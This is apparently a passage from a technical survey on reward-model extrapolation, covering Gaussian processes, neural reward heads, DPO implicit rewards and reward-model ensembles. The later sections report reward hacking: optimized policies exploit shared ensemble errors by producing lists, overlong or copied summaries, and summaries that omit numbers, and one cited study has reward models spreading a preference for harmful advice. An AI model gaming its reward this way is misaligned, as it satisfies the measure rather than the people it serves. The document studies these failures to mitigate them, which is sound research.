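| Kernel | Mean reward far from the data | Standard deviation far from the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared-exponential | Returns to the prior mean | Returns to its prior value |
| Squared-exponential, anchored at c | Returns to the reward of c | Returns to its prior value |
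| Linear | Continues in a straight line | Grows in proportion to distance |
| Linear plus squared-exponential | Continues in a straight line | Grows in proportion to distance |

Bıyık and colleagues suggest choosing between a linear and a more flexible model by tracking the probability that the reward is linear and asking questions that would determine whether it is, but they leave this to future work.

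### Gaussian processes on language-model embeddings

Recent work applies these methods to embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. Some of it calls a linear model a "Gaussian process". *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a Gaussian process over the embeddings of reasoning steps, but its reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, with a normal prior on the weights, so it extrapolates in a straight line.

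Other methods start from an ordinary reward model and add uncertainty estimates to its final part. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train a head of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. They apply the Laplace approximation to the head and use the resulting uncertainty to choose which pairs to show people.

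*RewardUQ* compares a Bayesian linear head with several kinds of ensemble. For a response with embedding z, the head's uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where

H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum is over the training pairs, where z⁺ is the embedding of the preferred response and z⁻ is the embedding of the other. Each pair reduces uncertainty only along the direction in which its two embeddings differ. In directions where no pair differs, only the ridge term λ limits the uncertainty.

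In most settings, the Bayesian head had the highest ranking score, which rewards confident correct predictions on a public benchmark and penalizes confident errors. It trailed an ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. Its performance also depended heavily on the embeddings. With embeddings from a general-purpose language model, it did worse than methods that fine-tune the language model itself, but it improved a lot with embeddings from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers did not optimize a policy against any of these reward models.

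Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) directly compare kernels on embeddings in *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression*. A user asks for something like family-friendly cities, and a language model grades up to 100 passages for relevance. A Gaussian process then predicts the relevance of the remaining passages, of which there are more than 100,000. On all four datasets, the squared-exponential kernel beat both a linear kernel and one based on the angle between embeddings. This is probably because a single request can have several separate groups of relevant passages, such as those about zoos and those about national parks. The squared-exponential kernel allows the score to peak around each group, whereas a linear score can only rise in one direction.

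These labels are grades rather than comparisons, so a score of 0 corresponds to the lowest grade. A passage unlike anything graded gets a score near 0, which is a sensible default for a search engine. The default is also easy to interpret in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses a Gaussian process to predict how often a language model will solve a given problem. The process has a prior mean of zero, which a logistic function converts into an initial predicted success rate of 50% for every problem.

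*LILO* (2025) fits a preference-based Gaussian process over the numerical settings being optimized rather than over text embeddings, which keeps the input space much smaller. A language model turns a person's written feedback into pairwise labels, and the Gaussian process uses these labels to model the utility of the settings.

### Wrong kernels, many dimensions and collapsed features

A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are reliable only if its kernel fits the reward function. Suppose the kitchen robot starts to spill at 1.2 meters per second, so that a trip at 1.5 meters per second is 5 points worse than a trip at 1 meter per second. With a length scale of 2, the model predicted a difference of +0.91 ± 0.10, so the true difference of −5 is more than 50 standard deviations below the prediction. You can't detect this mistake from labels on slower trips, because the reward changes smoothly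 at those speeds.

High dimension makes it harder to choose a good length scale. If the 4,096 entries of an embedding were independent with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses would be about 90 units apart. With a length scale of 1, their correlation would be practically zero, so almost every new response would get the prior mean. For a correlation of 0.5, the length scale would have to be about 77. But then a response moved 10 standard deviations along one direction would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the original, so the model would treat a response that is extreme in only one respect as similar to ordinary ones.

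Real embeddings are less spread out than this because their entries are related. The recommendation experiments also worked with 384 dimensions. Separate length scales would also help, but only in directions where the preference data vary.

Learning the features along with the Gaussian process can also make its uncertainty too low on unfamiliar inputs. In deep kernel learning, a neural network maps each input to features, and the kernel measures distances between those features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an unconstrained network can map an unfamiliar input to the same point as a familiar one, a failure it calls feature collapse. The Gaussian process then gives both inputs the same mean and the same low uncertainty.

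Training encourages feature collapse because the objective rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. Keeping two inputs apart adds complexity without improving the fit if their labels are the same. For example, if no comparison depends on whether a medical answer cites a real study, the network may discard that distinction. An answer with an invented citation would then have the same features as a good answer, and the Gaussian process would assign both the same uncertainty. The paper's own model, DUE, reduces feature collapse by constraining the network.

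## Neural reward models

How a neural network extrapolates depends on its architecture, which limits the functions it can represent; on training, which selects one of them; and on pretraining, which affects which states it represents as similar. Beyond the training data, the outputs of small networks that take a few measurements as input usually continue in a straight line, while those of image classifiers often drift toward a constant. When a reward model is built on a language model, its scores for unfamiliar text depend largely on how the pretrained network represents that text.

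### Straight lines beyond the data

A simple network passes a state's features through one or more layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a learned constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a network with two ReLU units gives the kitchen robot's trip at speed v a reward of

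r(v) = 2 max(0, v) − 1.5 max(0, v − 0.8).

The reward rises by 2 points per meter per second up to a speed of 0.8, and by 0.5 points above that. Neither unit switches on or off at higher speeds, so the slope stays at 0.5. Trips at 1, 3 and 11 meters per second score 1.7, 2.7 and 6.7.

Larger ReLU networks behave in the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and follows one linear formula in each. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

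That much follows from the architecture, but the position of the last bend and the slope after it depend on training. Hanin (2021) shows in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* that, for a single input feature, the networks with the smallest weights among those with one hidden layer that fit every data point exactly continue the line through the last two data points. In the earlier example of explanations with 0, 1 or 2 worked examples, that line has a slope of 0.5, which gives the rewards of 2.0 and 5.5 that we listed for the piecewise-linear network. Hanin considers it plausible, but doesn't prove, that gradient descent with a vanishing penalty on the weights finds such a network.

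Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a result for any number of features. Let f be the trained network and u any direction from the origin. Then for every step h > 0,

f((t + h)u) − f(tu) → βᵤh as t → ∞,

where the slope βᵤ depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime". In that regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by infinitely small steps of gradient descent. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, which makes the final function possible to analyze.

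Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths and widths, with different learning rates and batch sizes. The predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where fitted straight lines explained more than 99% of their variance in every case. The networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

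Even a linear function is hard to extrapolate if the data miss some directions. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealized network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training data surround the origin. When they held one feature constant in the training data, errors on inputs outside the data were much larger.

For example, if the fullness of the kitchen robot's cup is zero in every comparison, the first layer's weights on fullness keep their random starting values, as in a linear model without a penalty on the weights. Filling the cup then shifts every hidden unit by a random amount, and later layers turn these shifts into a change in reward. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore disagree about the full cup, and ensembles use such disagreement to detect unfamiliar states.

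### Other activation functions

Many transformers, the networks behind language models, use a smoother activation called GELU. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones, so one might expect a GELU network's output to grow on one side of the data and flatten on the other.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides of this range. Units with positive input weights control the right side and units with negative ones control the left, and fitting a symmetric curve usually takes both. The exception had only positive input weights and leveled off on the left. One GELU network with 64 units ended with a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100,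 while the true value was 40,000.

A network with sigmoid units, which each output a value between 0 and 1, leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no label exceeded 9. A bounded reward model can therefore still score unfamiliar states much higher than any labeled state.

An activation that matches the true function helps a network extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

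### Confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues also show that, because a ReLU classifier extrapolates in straight lines, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the predicted probability of some class arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem assumes that no region of the network gives two classes identical slopes, which they expect to be true of ordinary trained networks.

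The same argument applies to preferences. If a reward model's slope in some direction isn't zero, the difference in reward between a labeled state and a state farther in that direction grows without limit as the distance increases, and the Bradley–Terry probability approaches 0 or 1. In the two-unit example, the trip at 11 meters per second scores 5 points more than the trip at 1, so the model predicts that 99.3% of judges would choose the faster trip, although none has seen anything like it. Dividing all scores by a constant is a common remedy for overconfidence, but the model still reaches the same confidence farther away.

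Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored points. Far from the data, those networks give all classes nearly equal probability, much as a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior.

Training can also change a ReLU network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered them to make the classifier as confident as possible, and penalized that confidence. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets without much loss of accuracy on the original task. However, their theorem doesn't directly cover images, because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit and pixel values have a maximum.

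### Drift toward a constant

The outputs of image networks often approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs instead of growing without limit. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on shifted inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects. They measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do so, the closer the original network's outputs came to a constant.

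That constant was close to the one with the lowest average loss on the training data, which for squared loss is the average label. Some of the networks also predicted how uncertain each output was, and this predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking to zero.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the sizes of the learned features:

1. During training, each layer's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie.
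2. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. The loss accumulates from layer to layer.
3. Little of the input's influence reaches the output, which then comes mostly from the biases. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant answer.

A related finding may help explain the last step. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) prove that deep linear networks with biases learn the best constant answer before they use the input. The paper also reports the same pattern in nonlinear image networks.

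The theory of why neural networks drift toward a constant output on unfamiliar inputs is less complete than the theory of why they extrapolate linearly. For deep, wide ReLU networks trained on two classes, Kang and colleagues prove that features must lie along one narrow direction in each layer to produce a large output. They hypothesize that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually miss this direction, and measurements on two image datasets support this.

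Drift can make an agent cautious. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly into one of ten classes, lost 4 points for a wrong answer and got 0 for abstaining. A network predicted the reward of each option, and the agent chose the option with the highest prediction. Guessing a class at random earns −3.5 points on average, so a network whose predictions drift toward each option's average reward ranks abstaining first. The agent abstained more often as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

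A reward model trained on comparisons lacks this safeguard. If it gave every state the same reward, its loss would be 0.69 per comparison whatever that reward was, so no constant is better than any other. The network might still drift toward a constant, but nothing in the loss makes that constant lower than the rewards of good labeled states. The same is true of a Gaussian process's prior mean. Kang and colleagues didn't test networks trained on comparisons.

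Reported exceptions to this tendency toward a constant output include adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to change the output. An optimizer similarly searches for inputs with unusually high scores, so a tendency that holds on average offers limited protection against it.

### Large inputs and unfamiliar patterns

The two patterns involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues move ever farther along a ray, so the input values grow. Kang and colleagues change the pattern in an image but keep its pixel values within the usual range.

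A ReLU network without biases can give an output near zero for an unfamiliar input, yet that output grows linearly as the input is scaled up. Multiplying the input by any positive t multiplies every unit's output by t, so f(tx) = t f(x). Kang and colleagues prove their main theorem for such networks, with inputs of length at most 1. If an unfamiliar pattern of length 1 produces features so small that the output is only 0.01, the same pattern made 1,000 times larger produces an output of 10.

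Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings similarly. They expect growth without limit in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Straight-line extrapolation is therefore probably the greater danger for robotics reward models that take raw speeds and distances as input, since a robot may well move faster or farther than in any labeled clip.

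Text differs from both cases because an optimizer can't make a word 1,000 times larger. It can only choose other words or write more of them. Many current language models also normalize their final vector, which limits the reward. If the vector has 4,096 entries with a root-mean-square value of 1, its length is 64. With reward weights of length 0.1, no text can score above 6.4 or below −6.4.

The proofs above don't cover transformers, and the evidence of drift in text comes from one dataset and one small model, DistilBERT. The claim that current language-model reward models follow either pattern on unfamiliar text is a conjecture.

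### A linear reward on a pretrained embedding

The linear layer that developers add to a trained language model to make a reward model is called a scalar head. It is a single list of weights, w. For a prompt x and response y,

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the embedding, the vector that the language model computes for the whole text.

Because h is linear in the embedding, everything we said about linear reward models applies to it. But the optimizer chooses text, so extrapolation also depends on how the network embeds unfamiliar text. With feature collapse, for example, a strange response can get nearly the same embedding as a good one, and therefore nearly the same reward.

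Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how one comparison affects a response outside the data. Suppose the embeddings stay fixed and one small step of gradient descent updates w. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, the reward of an unseen response with embedding h changes by

Δr = η g h · (h⁺ − h⁻).

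Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently gives the wrong choice. The unseen response gains reward if its embedding aligns better with the chosen response than with the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. If chosen responses tend to be longer and the embedding encodes length, other long responses gain reward too.

When separable preferences make a linear model's weights grow without limit, their direction still approaches that of the shortest weight vector w that scores every chosen response at least 1 point above the rejected one. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for responses of a single token (a word or piece of a word), the trained model correctly ranks every unseen pair that w ranks correctly. Whether w ranks a pair correctly depends on the embedding.

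Measurements on AI agents suggest that learned embeddings generalize better to new language models than to new benchmarks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a reward model to separate agents' successful attempts at a task from failed ones. On attempts by a language model missing from the training data, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure with an average probability of 0.795 after training on one other model's attempts. This rose to 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for models included in training. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the reward model did no better than an encoder with no such training, and adding more benchmarks to the training data didn't help.

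### Learning features that matter to the optimized policy

Developers usually train the language model along with the head, so the embedding changes as well. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze feature learning in a much simpler setting. A state x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its true reward depends on a single weighted sum of them:

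r*(x) = q(θ · x),

where θ is an unknown direction and q is a polynomial that never exceeds some maximum. The labels are noisy rewards rather than comparisons. A network that finds θ and q scores every state correctly, including states unlike any in the data, because no other direction matters.

The best policy under a KL penalty reweights states by exp(r/τ), so errors on high-reward states matter most. The training therefore weights an example with label y by exp(y/τ₁).

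In the first stage, training aligns some of the hidden units with θ. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of them align if τ₁ exceeds a threshold that doesn't grow with d. The number of examples needed to make initial progress depends on how hard θ is to detect from the reward. For example, if the reward is −(θ · x)², opposite values of θ · x get the same reward, so the labels have no linear correlation with θ · x. They do correlate with its square, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d. If τ₁ is too small, a few misleading high-reward examples may dominate before the units align with θ.

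The second stage freezes the hidden units and fits the output weights for a policy with its own penalty strength, τ₂, which can be lower than the first stage's. Higuchi and colleagues bound how much true reward this policy loses relative to a target policy. Lowering τ₂ brings the policy closer to a target that strongly favors high rewards, but also amplifies any error in the fitted reward.

The bound gets worse in a setting closer to practice, where the weights on the examples come from an earlier proxy reward instead of the labels. A poor proxy can concentrate the weight on a narrow region that it scores highly, leaving few effective examples elsewhere. Higuchi and colleagues identify this as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization.

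These are upper bounds, so they show how large the loss could be but don't prove that it occurs. The setting also avoids the hardest cases, because normally distributed states leave no region entirely uncovered and the second stage excludes states too far out in the directions the network uses.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes the same formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, this gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

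r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Every policy defines an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to generate it than the reference policy is. An explicit reward model computes the score with a scalar head. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so comparing them is a good test of how architecture affects extrapolation.

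In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in five settings. In three, they trained on one dataset of conversations and tested on five others. In the fourth, the prompts stayed the same but different language models wrote the responses. In the fifth, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

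In the first three settings, the explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of tests on familiar data but 95.2% of tests on shifted data. The differences were modest. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

Razin and colleagues later found that the result depends on the kind of shift. They trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured average accuracy:

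| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. After training on math, both types had close to chance accuracy on chat and code.

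Implicit models are less accurate on reworded responses because they score the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely even when the two mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of these statements, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only about 2% of the time. Training had lowered the implicit models' rewards for responses that meant the same as the chosen ones.

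Another explanation was that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never wrote one.

A newer benchmark of diverse preferences, *RMGAP* (2026), reports an average score of 55.4 for the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model and 68.0 for an explicit reward model also based on Llama. The two models were trained on different data, so the type of reward model may not explain the whole gap.

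Lin and colleagues also trained a policy with each type of reward model. They started with a small DPO-trained model whose length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. Two more rounds of training, in which a reward model labeled the policy's new responses, raised this to 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Because a scalar head generalizes more widely, it can also spread the effects of bad labels. Puri and Prakash trained reward models and ordinary language models on the same 1,000 pairs, which favored harmful advice in one field. The preference for harmful advice spread to unrelated questions far more strongly in the reward models. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the reward models had already been trained on other preference data, and the language models' scores came from the likelihood of each answer rather than from DPO's formula.

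## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models fit to the same task and used together. It gives each state an average score and a spread, called ensemble disagreement. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from member to member. The spread serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but outside the support of the preference data it is informative only if the members extrapolate differently.

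In the earlier example, explanations with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples had fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. Suppose two networks match these rewards, but beyond x = 2 one continues with a slope of 0.5 and the other with a slope of −0.5. At x = 10, eight steps beyond the data, they predict 5.5 and −2.5, a difference of 8 points. Their average is 1.5, the same as at x = 2, so any penalty for disagreement makes x = 2 the better choice. If both networks continue with a slope of 0.5, they both predict 5.5 at x = 10, where the true reward is −12.5. The spread is then zero, and no rule for combining the two identical scores can reveal the error.

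Training makes this kind of agreement likely. A slope of −0.5 requires a bend at x = 2 or later, and the labels can be fit without one. Hanin showed that the networks with the smallest weights continue the last line segment. If gradient descent finds such networks, changing the random seed won't change the slope. An ensemble of small networks is more likely to disagree about the kitchen robot's full cup than about a very fast trip, because training can leave the random starting weights that affect the full cup unchanged.

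### Errors that members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the average's error = V_shared + V_own / J,

expected disagreement = V_own × (J − 1) / J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across members. Suppose V_shared and V_own are both 1, so a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models lowers this to 1.2, and averaging 100 lowers it only to 1.01. The expected disagreement is 0.8 with five models and 0.99 with 100. It depends entirely on V_own, the part of the error that averaging removes.

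We can also express this result as an effective number of independent members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise this number above 2.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the gap in reward between a policy trained on the average of n reward models and one trained on the true reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. This requires the models' errors to cancel when averaged, so the result doesn't hold for errors the models share.

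Comparing the members' scores can't measure the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error. The scores stay the same, so they are equally consistent with both versions of the true reward. Measuring the shared error takes outside evidence, such as human judgments or an exact check of the answer.

If engineers estimate each ensemble member's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score from the member's score, the judge's own noise enters every estimate and looks like an error that all members share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors solves this problem, because the covariance between the error estimates made with one judge and those made with the other contains neither judge's noise. An exact verifier and a language model are more credible as an independent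 pair than two closely related language models.

### Sources of diversity

Engineers can make the members of an ensemble differ in several ways:

| Source | What differs | What all members share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seeds | Starting weights of the reward head and order of the data | Pretrained network and labels |
| Bootstrap samples | The comparisons used for training | Pretrained network |
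| Separate heads | The final layers | The embedding of every response |
| Adapters | Small trainable additions to the network's layers | The frozen pretrained weights |
| Dropout masks | The entries that a random mask removes from the embedding | One trained network |
| Separate pretraining | The whole network's weights and the sample of pretraining text | Architecture, text corpus and labels |

Separate heads add little computation because the language model processes each response only once. But feature collapse affects every head in the same way, so adding heads won't help detect it.

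The penalty on the weights also affects how much the heads disagree. A ridge penalty sets a linear head's weight to zero in any direction that no comparison tests, so all the heads agree there. *RewardUQ* instead penalizes each head's distance from its own random starting weights, which preserves disagreement in those directions.

### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores of several reward models:

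- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also test the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

Suppose five members score an odd response at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all of them score an ordinary response at 2.5. The odd response wins on the mean, 3 to 2.5, because one member overestimates it. It loses under the worst-case rule, where its score is 2, and under the mean minus one standard deviation, where its score is 1. The worst-case rule prevents overestimation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response.

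The cautious rules can reject a better response when one member scores it too low. If an excellent response scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, it beats the ordinary response on the mean but loses under both cautious rules. The median picks the better response in both examples, but it fails once three of the five members share the same error.

The worst-case rule gives lower scores as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 averages 1.9. The effect of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by using the standard deviation instead.

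*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing such rules with a reward model that outputs a probability distribution. The score to optimize then follows from a single principle, which the paper derives both from Bayesian inference and from robust optimization.

### A common zero

Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so each ensemble member can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt. Suppose one member scores responses at r₁ and another at r₂ + 10. The extra 10 doesn't change how the average ranks responses to that prompt, because it raises all their averages equally. But the minimum is r₁ unless r₁ exceeds r₂ by more than 10, so the second member otherwise has no influence. The constant also makes the spread of scores a misleading measure of disagreement. If r₁ and r₂ are equal everywhere, the members predict the same preference in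 every comparison, yet their scores have a standard deviation of 5 for every response.

To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added the training term η(r⁺ + r⁻)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses and η is 0.01. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The ensemble members' zero points could still differ on prompts unlike those in training. For choosing between two responses, the spread in the reward difference across members is a safer measure because each member's constant cancels.

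### Ensembles fine-tuned from one model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among fine-tuned language models is a useful measure of uncertainty. They fine-tuned all members of each ensemble from the same pretrained model, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each member had its own random final layer and its own bootstrap sample, which counted every comparison either twice or not at all.

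The first experiment used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. From each random batch of 16 pairs, it selected the pair on which the members' predicted choice probabilities varied most. Preference data doesn't fix the zero point of each member's rewards, but adding a constant to those rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they could still be compared across members. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

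Informative disagreement could have produced the same result if all the pairs were about equally useful. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a separate reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth and used it to label new training data. This let them compare an ensemble's disagreement about each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error.

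The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. For example, when the average prediction for an answer was 70%, people chose that answer about 70% of the time. Good calibration of the average is therefore weak evidence that the spread of the members' predictions is informative.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and choosing questions by disagreement among them helped in about three quarters of their tasks. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several language models, though this loses some of the efficiency that makes fine-tuning attractive. Their experiments cover only summarization, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

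Coste and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion by measuring what happens when a policy optimizes against an ensemble. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned five smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels before fine-tuning.

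The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization with either clean or flipped labels, while the mean overoptimized only with flipped labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

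Disagreement also changed during training. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. Optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses on which the members disagreed, so different seeds created some useful diversity. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Gleave and Irving found, which they measured on ordinary summaries rather than on the outputs of an optimized policy.

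However, the experiment can't detect errors that the smaller models share with the gold model, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured success. If the gold model favored long answers, for example, longer answers would count as a real improvement.

### Ensembles with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and tested Gleave and Irving's suggestion directly. From the 25 reward models described earlier, they built ensembles of five that shared a pretrained model and ensembles of five in which each member had its own. They used each ensemble to choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. A larger reward model then compared the chosen response with one from the unoptimized policy. These are the win rates with 3-billion-parameter reward models:

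| Reward | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Assistant, shared pretraining | Assistant, separate pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The average single model won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies. Separate pretraining helped under every rule, and the mean did best in all four columns. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for summaries with smaller reward models.

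The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's average score for the trained policy from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a mean ensemble that shared pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a mean ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining greatly reduced the damage from stronger optimization but did not prevent it.

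These figures may be too favorable, since the larger reward model used for evaluation was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a different language model, not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. We would expect this if the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

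Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policy's outputs that the ensemble failed to prevent. They found five, even with separate pretraining:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.
- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that those summaries copied from the post also doubled in length.
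- **Brevity.** When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same news summaries left out numerical details, which removes one way of being wrong.

The bias toward length fits the example of two networks that both continue at a slope of 0.5. People preferred slightly longer summaries within the range they saw, and every member extrapolated that trend to much longer ones. Copying followed the same pattern. Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The members probably scored lists highly because of something else they had in common, such as the pretraining corpus or a feature that often accompanies lists.

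Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two answers are nearly tied, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy far from this data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest methods that account for distance from the preference data, such as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process.

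### Comparing methods for estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

- **Head ensemble:** 20 small networks that read the same frozen embedding.
- **Adapter ensemble:** eight sets of adapters, each with its own linear reward head.
- **Dropout:** one model trained with DPO, whose implicit reward the researchers compute under 20 random masks.
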